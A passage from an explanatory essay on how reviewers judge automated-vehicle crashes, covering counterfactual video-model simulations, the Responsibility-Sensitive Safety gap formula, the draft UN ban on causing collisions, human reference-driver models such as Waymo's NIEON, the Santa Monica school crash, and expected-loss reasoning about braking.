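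The existing models Vista and GEM generated a collision in only 9 and 12 per cent of scenes, respectively, even from half a second before impact, when most of these crashes must already have been very hard to prevent. The simulated car often slowed or stopped although the path it was given led into the crash. In other videos, the gap between the vehicles stopped closing or the other vehicle vanished.

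The researchers then trained their own model on a mixture of ordinary driving and accident videos, and it generated the collision in 86 per cent of scenes. It also generated false collisions in 4 of 50 safe clips from the same video collection, compared with 1 of 50 for each of the older models, but these counts are too small to be confident of a difference. The new model had an advantage because it was trained on other videos from that collection.

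In a further test, the researchers drove a van towards a pedestrian dummy and used the models to choose between braking and driving on. Once the dummy started to enter the van's path, the new model led to braking every time, compared with 30 per cent of the time for Vista.

This bias would make almost any crash look avoidable to a reviewer. If a model rarely generates a collision, the car will appear to escape whether it brakes, steers or does nothing. Re-running the original action would reveal the bias, because Vista would have failed to reproduce 91 of the 100 crashes even when started half a second before impact. The Chandler simulation was less prone to it because the other vehicle followed a path taken from the reconstruction, so it could not avert the crash by vanishing or slowing down.

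The new model's 86 per cent is encouraging, but it applies to a starting point that leaves a car little time to act. In the van example, the uncertain cases lie between 1.5 and 2 seconds before impact, and a model has to be reliable over that longer period to settle them.

### Why an avoidable crash may not be a wrong decision

A collision was avoidable if some action would have prevented it, but that doesn't establish that the software had any reason to choose that action at the time. Three seconds before the impact, for example, the other vehicle may have been a van parked in a driveway with its lights off, and a car can't brake hard for every parked van.

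A reviewer therefore needs to know when the first sign of danger appeared and the last moment at which the car could have avoided the crash. If the van's reversing lights came on 2.5 seconds before the impact, the software then had about 0.9 seconds in which to start responding and still stop in time. Reviewers could still disagree about whether the lights were enough reason to brake. If the lights came on 1.2 seconds before the impact, braking could no longer have prevented it.

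Even when braking could not have prevented a crash, a different earlier choice by the software might have. Suppose a hedge hid the van until the car was 18 metres away. At 54 km/h the car needed 23.6 metres to stop, so it could not have braked in time once the van came into view. At 36 km/h it would have needed only about 12 metres, and braking would have prevented the crash. Whether the car should slow to 36 km/h at every hidden driveway depends on how often vehicles back out of them and how much delay is acceptable, neither of which is in the stopping-distance formula.

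## Whether the vehicle broke a rule or caused the collision

Reviewers can also judge a vehicle's conduct by asking whether it followed the rules. In practice, people often run together three findings that need separate evidence:

- **Breach:** the vehicle did something that traffic law forbids or failed to do something it requires.
- **Causal contribution:** the collision would not have happened, or would have been less severe, if the vehicle had behaved differently.
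- **Legal liability:** the law makes a person or company pay for the harm, or punishes them for it.

The Waymo vehicle that passed a stopped school bus in Austin broke a rule without causing a collision. In the Key Largo case, the jury assigned Tesla a third of the responsibility, although the driver had bent down to find his phone.

Causal contribution is the broadest of the three. Taken literally, it covers a car that was merely on the road, because the crash would not have happened without it. Reviewers therefore usually count only conduct that fell short of some standard, and they have to choose that standard before they can decide causation.

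### A green light and a false alarm

In the invented green-light case from earlier, the van's driver broke the rule and caused the collision by running the red light, but the car braked late. If it should have braked sooner, its delay also contributed. Liability would fall mostly on the van's driver, though a court that divides damages by fault might assign a share to the company behind the car.

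In another invented case, a driverless car is travelling at 72 km/h when its software mistakes a shadow for an obstacle and brakes at 8 metres per second squared. A car is following 33 metres behind at the same speed. Its driver starts braking one second later, at 5 metres per second squared, and hits the driverless car at about 16 km/h.

The false alarm contributed to this crash, because without it neither car would have braked. Whether the driverless car broke a rule depends on the country. Germany's road traffic regulations forbid a driver to brake hard without a compelling reason, but they also generally require the driver behind to leave enough room for a sudden stop. Both vehicles could therefore have broken a rule. Many people would blame the driver behind without asking why the car in front had stopped.

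### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed a way to settle such cases by calculation. They wrote the paper at Mobileye, a company that develops automated driving technology. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), interprets the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. It turns five common-sense rules into mathematics:

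1. Don't hit another car from behind.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Don't insist on your right of way if others fail to give it.
4. Be careful where visibility is limited.
5. If you can avoid a collision without causing another, do so.

For one car following another, the model defines a minimum safe gap:

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/2b − v_f²/2B

The symbols have these meanings:

- d is the minimum gap between the front of the rear car and the back of the front car. If the formula gives a negative number, the minimum is zero.
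- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars.
- ρ is the rear car's response time.
- a is the most the rear car might accelerate during that time.
- b is the least braking the rear car must then apply.
- B is the hardest braking expected of the front car.

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it responds, on the pessimistic assumption that it is speeding up. The third is the rear car's braking distance, and the last is the front car's. Braun (2018), in *Minimum safe distance*, corrected a small error in the original derivation. The formula above comes from the later version of the paper.

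Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with ρ = 1 second, a = 1, b = 5 and B = 8 metres per second squared. The minimum gap is 20 + 0.5 + 44.1 − 25 = 39.6 metres, or about two seconds of driving at that speed.

#### The proper response

If the gap is smaller than the minimum, the situation is "dangerous", and the model defines a "proper response" for each car. During the response time, the rear car may do anything except accelerate at more than a. After that, it must brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again. The front car must not brake harder than B.

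RSS has a similar formula for the sideways gap, because cars can collide only if they are too close in both directions. The gap that became unsafe last determines how the cars must respond. If a car swerves in just ahead of another, the sideways gap is the last to become unsafe, so the swerving car must stop moving sideways. If it doesn't, it is responsible for the collision even though the other car hits it from behind.

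Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that cars on a road with parallel lanes will not collide if they all respond properly. So if two cars do collide there and the model's assumptions hold, at least one of them must have responded improperly. RSS is therefore useful for assigning blame as well as for planning a drive.

Under RSS, a car can also be responsible for failing to make up for someone else's mistake. If the other car does not respond properly, this car must take evasive action if it can do so within set limits on braking and steering and without breaching its duties to anyone else. To determine what would work, RSS assumes that the other car will keep its current acceleration or, if it is slowing, keep slowing until it stops. A van approaching a red light at constant speed would therefore be expected to run it. If the situation already counted as dangerous and the car with the green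 light could have braked safely but did not, that car would be partly responsible.

### Assigning blame from a log

A reviewer can apply the model to a reconstructed collision in four steps:

1. Calculate the actual and minimum gaps at each moment, both lengthways and sideways.
2. Work backwards from the impact to find when the situation became dangerous.
3. Compare each vehicle's acceleration from that moment on with its proper response.
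4. If one vehicle failed to respond properly, check whether the other had a permitted way to escape.

The positions should come from the reconstruction, not just from the software's list of objects. Otherwise, if the car never detected a pedestrian, it would appear never to have been in a dangerous situation with her.

In the false-alarm case, the gap was 33 metres and the front car braked at 8 metres per second squared. The finding depends on B, the hardest braking that the rules allow for:

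| Value of B (m/s²) | Minimum gap | Was the rear car too close beforehand? | Did the front car brake too hard? | Responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 31.3 m | No | Yes | Driverless car |
| 7 | 36.0 m | Yes | Yes | Both |
| 8 | 39.6 m | Yes | No | Car behind |

The log is the same in all three rows. If B is 6, the driver behind kept a safe gap and then responded as the model requires. If B is 8, that driver was too close from the start and should already have been braking.

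### What IEEE 2846 standardises

The standard IEEE 2846, published in 2022, lists assumptions of this kind about other road users that a safety model should include in common situations, such as how hard the vehicle ahead might brake or how fast a pedestrian might move. Developers and regulators choose the values, and the standard does not determine who was responsible for a crash.

The values matter in the green-light case too, where changing the van's assumed braking by 1 metre per second squared can determine whether the car had a fair chance to avoid it. Suppose both vehicles are travelling at 30 mph, and the car has no reason to brake while the van can still stop short of the car's path. The car needs 19.5 metres to stop, allowing half a second to respond and braking of 7 metres per second squared. If reviewers assume the van can brake at 5 metres per second squared, the van can still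 stop until 1.3 seconds before the impact, when the car is 18 metres from the van's path and too close to stop. If they assume the van can manage only 4, it can no longer stop from 1.7 seconds before the impact, when the car still has 22.5 metres and can stop in time.

A shared list of assumptions makes it harder for a company to hide such a choice in its software, though two companies can still choose different numbers.

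### The case for rules, and its limits

Reviewing by rule is attractive mainly because outsiders can check the result. Two reviewers given the same reconstruction and parameters should reach the same finding, whichever company built the car and whether its software uses hand-written rules or one neural network. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to confirm that the rules for following another car prevent collisions within the model. The proof can also carry over to program code generated from it.

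Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also argue that the statistical alternative is impractical. They estimate that demonstrating a fatality rate of one per billion hours would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and that any change to the planning software would mean driving those miles again. This is a good reason to have rules, but it doesn't show that these rules are the right ones.

The parameters are the obvious weakness, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge. If B is very large, the rear car must treat every car ahead as if it were standing still. In the worked example, that raises the minimum gap from 39.6 to 64.6 metres, which would make dense traffic impossible. If B is too small, a car can follow dangerously closely without being blamed under the model. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose the values. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) points out that the line RSS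 draws between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a particular society accepts, so the choice is partly social.

Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model* says that a car that follows RSS "will never cause an accident". That is true only if "cause" means a failure to follow RSS under the chosen parameters. In the false-alarm case, setting B at 8 would clear the driverless car of causing a crash that began with its own mistake.

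Even explicit traffic laws can also be hard to turn into rules for an automated vehicle. Mobileye's *RSS Explained* calls explicit rules, such as speed limits and stop signs, easy for the vehicle to follow, and keeps RSS for the implicit ones. The school-bus violations suggest that this is too optimistic. The rule about stopping is explicit, but the vehicle has to recognise that the bus is loading children and that the rule still applies after the vehicle has stopped.

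Sometimes breaking a rule is the right choice. Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* gives the example of an object that suddenly appears in front of the car. The car should swerve into the next lane if that won't cause another collision, even if it crosses a line it isn't supposed to cross. A reviewer who only counted broken rules would treat the swerve as a fault in the software.

A vehicle can be blameless under RSS and still drive badly, which is the objection I find hardest to answer on the model's own terms. A fleet that brakes for shadows every day might never be responsible under RSS for a rear-end crash, as long as it never brakes harder than B. RSS has no test for what the software was braking for, so a reviewer has to find that out separately.

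### The UN ban on causing collisions

The draft UN rules required an automated driving system to comply with traffic rules and stated that its driving behaviour "shall not cause collisions". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026) objected to both requirements in comments to NHTSA in February, although it supported adopting the global regulation as a whole.

On collisions, the Alliance argued that an absolute ban doesn't account for blocked sensors, unpredictable road users and the physics of stopping. It said the requirement remained absolute despite a footnote in the draft about how complex causation is. It wanted a ban on unreasonable risk instead. It also argued that a federal standard can't simply incorporate traffic laws, because American states and localities write their own and these laws often call for judgement.

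Part of the objection to the collision clause seems overstated. The draft prohibits causing a collision, not being in one, and a car hit by a driver running a red light would not normally have caused the crash. The law firm Sidley also quotes a separate duty in the draft for when a collision "cannot be avoided", so the drafters expected some collisions to be unavoidable. The Alliance's objection about blocked sensors is stronger. If mud covers a camera and the car then hits someone, its driving has caused the collision, even if the developer took every reasonable precaution. American law also requires vehicle standards to be objective, and a finding of causation comes from an investigation, not a repeatable test.

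In May 2026, SAE tried to clarify the text by proposing that a manufacturer should analyse the root cause of any collision during testing before approval. If the system had played a part, the manufacturer would have to show how it had dealt with the problem. After approval, the reporting process would handle collisions, taking account of the law of the country where they happened, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Under that proposal, the same driving could count as causing a collision in one country and not in another. Root causes may also be hard to find when one neural network does all the driving, a concern Japan raised with the UN working group in October, GlobalAutoRegs reports.

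Another proposal would have removed "collision" from the examples of a failure to meet the requirements, on the grounds that the system doesn't cause every collision and can't avoid every one (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation*). That is sensible, since a collision is a reason to investigate but doesn't by itself prove a failure.

The ban is probably still in the version that WP.29 adopted in June. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists the final changes, which concern numbering, fallback and data recording, and doesn't mention the collision clause. But the list is only a summary, so it doesn't confirm the exact wording.

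The rules also separately prohibit unreasonable disruption to traffic, which covers cars that drive badly without causing a crash. British guidance proposed in April, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), would clarify that cars may still make other drivers adjust their speed in normal interactions, such as joining from a slip road or slowing for traffic lights. Braking hard for a shadow is not a normal interaction, so a reviewer could find that the car broke this rule even if the driver behind was responsible for the crash.

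It is uncertain how strictly authorities will apply these clauses. The co-chair of the working group told WP.29 that the rules rely more on safety management, the manufacturer's safety case and monitoring in service than on pass/fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Regulation 185 could enter into force at the end of January, but the official guidance is not due for possible adoption until March 2027 (GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026)), so authorities may have to interpret the ban on causing collisions before they have agreed guidance.

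## Comparison with a reference driver

To judge decisions that a formula for safe gaps can't assess, such as whether to slow down outside a school, reviewers usually ask whether a good human driver would have done better. The answers vary with each reviewer's idea of a good driver, so engineers build a reference driver, which is a defined model of human driving. They put it in the vehicle's place in a counterfactual simulation and compare the outcomes.

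The designers have to decide whom the model represents. The average driver is sometimes drunk, tired or looking at a phone, so matching one is a low standard, while a racing driver would be an unsuitable standard for a taxi. They also have to decide whether the model drives the approach or takes over only when the danger appears, and most of the argument over the Waymo crash in Santa Monica is about this second choice.

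### "Careful and competent" in law

The reference driver in law is usually better than average but still human. UN Regulation 157, the lane-keeping regulation, requires a vehicle to perform at least to the level at which "a competent and careful human driver could minimize ..." (quoted in Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024, *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*). The UN rules of June 2026 set a similar minimum. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

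The survey *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) interprets "careful" as noticing risks in time and "competent" as handling the car well, which is most evident in critical situations. A driver can have either quality without the other. The survey also warns that a driver model can be too careful, because a vehicle required to match it would drive too cautiously to be much use.

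Developers have mostly tested for competence. In *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving*, Reddy, Nassif and colleagues (2024) criticise simulated tests for focusing on avoiding collisions and not matching what regulators require when they authorise and monitor vehicles. They propose judging a vehicle's driving as a whole, in single scenarios and over time on the road.

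Neither adjective has a numerical definition. A jury can still decide whether a driver was careful, but a simulation needs a response time in seconds and a limit on braking.

### The driver models in Regulation 157

An annex to Regulation 157 describes two models as guidance on whether a human could have prevented a crash. They cover three motorway situations: another vehicle cuts in, the vehicle ahead changes lane and reveals a slower one, or the vehicle ahead brakes. Both models include braking but not steering.

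When another vehicle cuts in, the first model works in four steps:

1. It ignores the other vehicle's sideways movement up to 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane.
2. Once the vehicle moves further than that, the model takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds before it can brake.
3. It then brakes only if the time to collision is below 2 seconds.
4. Its braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 7.6 metres per second squared.

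The model handles abrupt lane changes poorly because its delay is fixed at 1.15 seconds. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has its side 0.85 metres from the lane marking. If it drifts across at 0.5 metres per second, it will be 0.1 metres over the line by the time the model can brake, but if it swerves at 1.5 metres per second, it will be 1.25 metres over.

The second model, the Fuzzy Safety Model, uses fuzzy logic, which allows a situation to be partly dangerous. The model predicts the other vehicle's path and calculates two scores between 0 and 1. The defensive driving score measures how far the situation has moved from defensive driving, and the crash score measures how close a crash is. While the crash score is zero, the model brakes gently, in proportion to the defensive driving score, at up to 4 metres per second squared. Once the crash score rises above zero,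 the model can brake at up to 6 metres per second squared.

#### A test against real drivers

Olleja and colleagues tested both models on 38 near-crashes from a US study that recorded the everyday driving of more than 3,000 volunteers. In each near-crash, another car cut in abruptly and the volunteer avoided a crash by braking. The researchers removed the volunteer's braking, kept the car at a constant speed from the moment that braking had begun, and used each model to determine when the car would brake.

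The first model braked in 34 of the 38 events. It braked later than the human in 27 of those, with a median delay of half a second. It crashed in three events, all involving a fast sideways movement. Without braking, 24 of the 38 events would have ended in a collision, so the model failed to prevent one in eight of those collisions.

The fuzzy model never crashed, but it braked earlier than the human in 28 of the 38 events. It braked a median of 0.7 seconds earlier, and more than 2 seconds earlier in five events. In one event, it braked for a car two lanes away.

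The volunteers were probably not exceptional drivers. Two thirds of those in the sample were under 35, and Olleja and colleagues believe the group was closer to average or slightly below average than to careful and competent. But the sample excluded events in which distraction had played a part, so these were ordinary drivers who were not distracted. A model of a careful and competent driver should have performed at least as well as they did.

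A reviewer could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same crash depending on which model they used. The first model might class a crash as unpreventable even though ordinary drivers regularly avoid crashes like it. The fuzzy model might brake at an early wobble that a sensible driver would ignore, making a crash look preventable when no human would have prevented it.

### Waymo's NIEON model

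Waymo (2022) introduced its reference driver, NIEON, as an ideal state for a human driver. The name stands for a non-impaired driver with eyes always on the conflict. The model's response time varies by situation. The company compares its software with the model when it evaluates new releases, as Waymo (2022) explained later that year.

Crash analysts traditionally used standard reaction times for drivers, such as 1.25 seconds for a common but unexpected signal like brake lights. In experiments with a braking vehicle ahead, average times ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, and test conditions explained 88 per cent of the differences between studies. In head-on conflicts, drivers often wait before responding. *Benchmarking Driver Responses in Head-On Conflicts* (2026) attributes this delay partly to uncertainty, and criticises earlier research for applying general reaction times to different types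 of conflict.

It is also hard to decide when to start measuring reaction time. A driver approaching a red light expects the car ahead to brake, so the time between its brake lights coming on and the driver's own braking is not a useful measure of reaction time.

#### How the response time is derived

Waymo's researchers start the clock at the first surprising evidence. They apply the method in four steps:

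1. They write down what the driver would have expected, for example that the vehicle ahead would keep going, and the surprising alternative, that it is braking.
2. In video of a real conflict, they mark the first visible evidence against the expectation.
3. They mark the moment when the alternative has become clear. For a vehicle ahead, this is when the angle it fills in the driver's view grows by 0.05 radians per second. The time between the two marks is the "ramp-up time".
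4. They find when the real driver began to brake or steer, and fit a line through all the events.

For rear-end conflicts, they used 36 crashes and near-crashes in which the driver was unimpaired and looking ahead. The fitted line, in seconds, was:

response time = 0.63 + 0.47 × ramp-up time

The model driver responds in 0.63 seconds if the vehicle ahead brakes so hard that the danger is clear at once, and in 1.57 seconds if the evidence takes 2 seconds to build up. Waymo has since fitted lines relating response time to this build-up time for other kinds of conflict.

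The method is more realistic than a fixed delay, but its estimates are less precise than their two decimal places suggest. The correlation between ramp-up time and response time was 0.55, so ramp-up time explains only about 30 per cent of the variation in response time. NIEON uses a single estimate for each situation, while some real attentive drivers would respond sooner and others later. The marks also depend partly on judgement. Two people marked each video, and they had to discuss only differences of 0.3 seconds or more.

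Once NIEON responds, it brakes harder than either of the UN models, and it can also swerve:

| | Regulation 157, first model | Regulation 157, fuzzy model | NIEON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay before braking | Fixed, 1.15 s | Depends on predicted risk | Depends on how fast the evidence builds up |
| Hardest braking | 7.6 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 8.3 m/s² |
| Time to reach it | 0.6 s | About 0.5 s | About 0.3 s |
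| Can steer? | No | No | Yes |

#### Published results

*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) compared NIEON with Waymo's software in the reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler. The comparison covered the 16 cases in which the software, as the responder, had needed an emergency manoeuvre. The software prevented 12 of the crashes and NIEON 10. Compared with the original crashes, the software reduced the risk of serious injury by 93 per cent and NIEON by 84 per cent.

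A difference of two crashes out of 16 is small, although the software also had the lower injury risk in every case. The comparison was demanding for the software in some respects. Kusano et al. (2023), in *Comparison of Waymo RO Crash Data*, call NIEON's constant attention "not an achievable state for real human drivers". The simulation also set the processing time for every part of Waymo's software near the slow end of its range.

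The results compare Waymo's software with Waymo's own driver model, NIEON, in Waymo's simulator. Olleja and colleagues tested the UN models on real near-crashes, but no outside team appears to have done the same for NIEON.

#### The approach that the model inherits

NIEON takes over only when a conflict begins. Until then, it copies the speed and position of the vehicle under test. Scanlon and colleagues chose this design to separate "conflict avoidance" from "collision avoidance". Conflict avoidance includes leaving a good gap, keeping to the speed limit and allowing for places where someone could be hidden. Collision avoidance is the hard braking or steering that follows once something has gone wrong. Scanlon and colleagues state that NIEON measures only collision avoidance.

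Having the model approach at the same speed as the software makes sense for testing reactions. If the model approached more slowly, engineers couldn't tell whether a better result came from the lower speed or from the braking. But it also means that an automated vehicle gains no advantage over NIEON by approaching cautiously and no disadvantage by approaching too fast. For example, a vehicle that drove past a school at 40 mph would be compared with a model driver also going 40 mph.

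### The Santa Monica crash

At about 8.30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica. The fullest official account is the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), published in March. The car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school. It turned left onto 24th Street and headed north at 17 mph, on a dry road in daylight.

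Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane for a stop sign. The girl got out of the last one, on the side away from the Waymo car, and crossed quickly in front of it, behind a Chevrolet Suburban. The Waymo car braked and hit her near its right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

Early accounts differ on where the child came from. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the document that opened its investigation, describes her as running from behind a double-parked SUV. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026) mentions a parked SUV in its summary. The NTSB's account is probably more reliable because it draws on footage from a school camera and the Waymo itself. In that account, she got out of a vehicle waiting in a queue. The Suburban, which stood between her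 and the approaching Waymo, may be the SUV in the other accounts.

The correction matters for judging the approach because a queue of cars outside a school at drop-off time is an obvious place for children to get out.

#### Waymo's comparison

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety*, a blog post published within days of the crash, gives the impact speed as under 6 mph. It cites the company's "peer-reviewed model" for the claim that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. The post doesn't name the model, but in the copy of the statement in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, the phrase "peer-reviewed model" links to Waymo's introduction of NIEON.

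Peer review of a method doesn't cover every later use of it. Waymo's post doesn't include a response time, braking rate or distance for the model driver, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation. The NTSB doesn't give an impact speed in its account, but it reports that the car came to rest almost immediately after the impact, which is consistent with a low speed.

#### What the speeds imply

We can estimate how much earlier the car must have braked than the model driver if we assume that both braked at a constant 7 metres per second squared and reached the girl at the same spot. A car that slows from speed v to speed u at a constant deceleration a has a braking distance of (v² − u²)/(2a). In metres per second, 17 mph is 7.60, 14 mph is 6.26 and 6 mph is 2.68.

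- Slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes (7.60² − 2.68²)/14, or about 3.6 metres.
- Slowing from 17 to 14 mph takes (7.60² − 6.26²)/14, or about 1.3 metres.

The Waymo car therefore started braking about 2.3 metres earlier. At 17 mph, a car covers that distance in 0.3 seconds. If both had braked at NIEON's limit of 8.3 metres per second squared, the difference would be about 0.25 seconds.

The same method shows that a car braking equally hard from the same point would have stopped just short of the girl if it had been travelling at √(17² − 6²), or about 15.9 mph, a reduction of little more than 1 mph. This holds for any constant braking rate, because the rate cancels out.

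The table extends the calculation to other speeds, with braking at 7 metres per second squared:

| Approach speed | Car brakes when Waymo's car did | Car brakes 0.3 seconds later, like the model driver |
|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | Hits her at 6 mph | Hits her at 14 mph |
| 15 mph | Stops 0.4 m short | Hits her at about 11 mph |
| 12 mph | Stops 1.6 m short | Hits her at about 2 mph |
| 10 mph | Stops 2.2 m short | Stops 0.8 m short |

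On these figures, a human who reacted 0.3 seconds later than the software but approached at 10 mph would not have touched her.

This is an illustration, not a finding about the crash. It relies on Waymo's rounded speeds, assumes the brakes reach full force at once, and puts the girl in the same place in every case, although she would have kept moving. She was crossing from the car's left and was hit near its right headlight, so she was almost past the car. A slower car would have reached that spot later and might have missed her even without stopping.

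The NTSB places the crash in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet (12 metres) beyond the end of a 15 mph one. The car could have left the slower zone at exactly 15 mph and reached 17 mph by accelerating gently before it braked, so the figures don't show that it had been speeding. The table suggests that a 15 mph limit at the crash site might have prevented the collision.

### The dispute over reaction and caution

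Waymo called the reduction in speed "a demonstration of the material safety benefit of the Waymo Driver". This is plausible as a claim about braking. At 14 mph, the car would have had more than five times the kinetic energy it had at 6 mph, and a child might have been badly hurt. Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco who studies automated vehicles, partly defended Waymo to KQED, pointing out that its cars keep to the speed limit in school zones, while many human drivers don't, and that a faster collision would have been much more severe. He also criticised the company for not being more open with its data.

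The critics mostly accept that the software reacted quickly, but they object to how the vehicle drove in the seconds before the girl came into view. Koopman, in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, argues that the vehicle should be compared with a careful and competent driver who adjusts to the risks already apparent. In his view, a child appearing between vehicles during school drop-off is an ordinary event that such a driver would have prepared for. He calls conflict-based models like NIEON useful but insufficient, because they don't test whether the vehicle should have been driving more cautiously beforehand.

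In Axios' *Robot vs. human*, Koopman said that young drivers have faster reflexes but older drivers have much better safety records. He added that a careful driver might have taken a different route. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, told Axios that Waymo should release the video, partly to show what the girl was doing before she emerged.

NHTSA opened its investigation to establish what the critics had also asked, whether the vehicle "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. The agency also expects to examine how the software is meant to behave in and around school zones, whether the vehicle kept to posted speed limits, and what it did after the impact.

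Waymo's comparison is good evidence about the last second but not about the approach. If Waymo's model driver is NIEON, it arrived at the queue at 17 mph only because Waymo's car did.

*Better Than Whom?*, an article in the newsletter Changing Lanes, ranks Koopman's standard as stronger than NIEON. The arithmetic suggests that they are different tests, and that a driver can pass either one and fail the other. Waymo's car hit the child even though it passed the test of reactions. A human who approaches at 10 mph avoids her, even when braking too late to pass a test of reactions against Waymo's software.

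#### How slow is careful?

The weakness in the critics' case is that Koopman doesn't say how fast a careful driver would have passed the queue. After any low-speed crash, someone can work out that going slightly slower would have prevented it. The 15.9 mph figure comes from knowing exactly where the girl was, so no driver could have picked it beforehand.

The car may have been showing some caution, since it was travelling 8 mph below the limit. The software could have slowed for the queue, or the car could still have been gaining speed after the turn. The system log should show which. If the planned speed was rising towards 25 mph when the girl appeared, the software was treating the street as an ordinary one. If the software was keeping the speed down because of the parked and queuing vehicles, NHTSA would have to judge whether that speed was low enough.

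Investigators could also record how fast human drivers pass the school at the same hour with a queue in the other lane, and see where 17 mph falls in that range. The slower drivers' speeds would give some idea of how fast a careful driver goes on that street. The average speed would be the wrong benchmark, particularly if Riggs is right about how people drive near schools.

By September 2026, the NTSB's account was still marked preliminary, and neither agency appeared to have published a final finding.

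### Models that also drive the approach

Some newer models could in principle cover the approach as well as the reaction. In June, Waymo (2026) announced ReD (Reference Driver), developed with Delft University of Technology. Waymo describes it as a benchmark for a careful and competent driver and says it can show how such a driver anticipates risks and stays out of conflicts. Unlike NIEON, ReD does not rely on people to mark up videos. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023), an earlier Waymo paper, had already defined surprise as a quantity that software can compute.

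Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025) explain the method behind the reference driver in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*. The model keeps predicting how the traffic might develop and compares the predictions with its preferred outcomes, such as steady progress, no collisions and enough room to stop. As events turn out worse than expected, a measure of surprise builds up. When it passes a threshold, the model drops its plan and looks for a new one, which can involve braking, steering or both. This choice of manoeuvre matters because, as Johnson, Engström and colleagues (2025) point out in *Looking for an out*, most earlier experiments had concentrated on when people respond rather than how.

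Schumann and colleagues compared the model with human behaviour in three situations: a vehicle ahead brakes, an oncoming vehicle crosses into the lane, and a vehicle pulls out at an intersection without giving way. They adjusted the model's settings by hand to fit the first two and then ran it unchanged on the third, which is a fair test of whether it generalises. They report a close match with human timing and choice of manoeuvre. But all three situations begin with another vehicle doing something sudden, and none involves a pedestrian. The results therefore support using the model to measure reactions more than caution.

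To apply the model to Santa Monica, someone would have to start the simulation well before the queue and let the model set its own speed. The outcome would depend heavily on the model's assumptions about other people. Schumann and colleagues' driver assumes that others will follow the norms of the road until there is evidence that they won't, because a driver who feared every possible movement would brake constantly. The researchers specified the relevant norms for each situation, such as staying in lane or giving way. For a line of cars outside a school, they would have to specify how likely a child is to run out between them. The model will drive past at normal speed if that likelihood is close to zero, making Waymo's car look careful, but will slow to a crawl if it is high enough, making the same car look reckless.

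## What it would mean for the choice to be optimal

A reviewer could ask whether the vehicle chose the best option it had, given how likely each danger was and how much harm it could cause, instead of comparing the vehicle with a human driver. The answer can depend on whether the reviewer uses the information available to the vehicle at the time or what is known now.

A choice is optimal before the fact if it has the lowest expected loss of any option, given the information the vehicle had at the time. An option's expected loss is the sum of the losses from its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A choice is optimal after the fact if no other option would have led to a lower loss.

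### Braking for a bag

Suppose a driverless car detects an object on the road ahead. It has a 0.05 probability of being debris, and otherwise it is an empty bag. Hitting debris causes 100 units of harm, and hitting a bag causes none. Braking hard avoids the object, but there is a 0.02 probability that the car behind hits the driverless car, which causes 50 units of harm.

| Option | Cost if the object is debris | Cost if it is a bag | Expected cost |
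|---|---|---|---|
| Brake hard | 50 if the car behind hits, otherwise 0 | 50 if the car behind hits, otherwise 0 | 0.02 × 50 = 1 |
| Drive on | 100 | 0 | 0.05 × 100 = 5 |

Braking is the right choice before the fact. Suppose the car brakes, the object turns out to be a bag, and the vehicle behind hits the car. The actual cost is 50, while driving on would have cost nothing, so braking was the worse choice in hindsight. It was still the right decision, because the car could not tell that this object was a bag or that this driver would fail to stop.

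Over 1,000 such encounters, a fleet that always brakes would have about 20 rear-end crashes, for a total harm of 1,000. A fleet that always drives on would hit debris about 50 times, for a total harm of 5,000. But the object would have been a bag in 19 of the 20 rear-end crashes. A reviewer who saw only those crashes would conclude that the software kept causing collisions by braking for litter, and might recommend a change that made the total harm five times greater.

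Driving on is the better choice if the probability of debris is below 0.01, the point at which driving on and braking both have an expected loss of 1. A reviewer therefore doesn't need an exact probability, only good reason to think that it was above or below 0.01. The software's own estimate isn't enough. If it assigns 0.05 to objects that turn out to be debris only once in 200 times, the expected loss from driving on is actually 0.5, and braking was a mistake even though the software did the arithmetic correctly.

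### Which options count

The example has only two options, and a real car has more. Suppose that slowing gently would cut the cost of hitting debris to 10 and the chance of a rear-end crash to 0.002. Its expected cost would be 0.05 × 10 + 0.002 × 50 = 0.6, which is lower than that of hard braking. Hard braking was therefore optimal only among the original two options.

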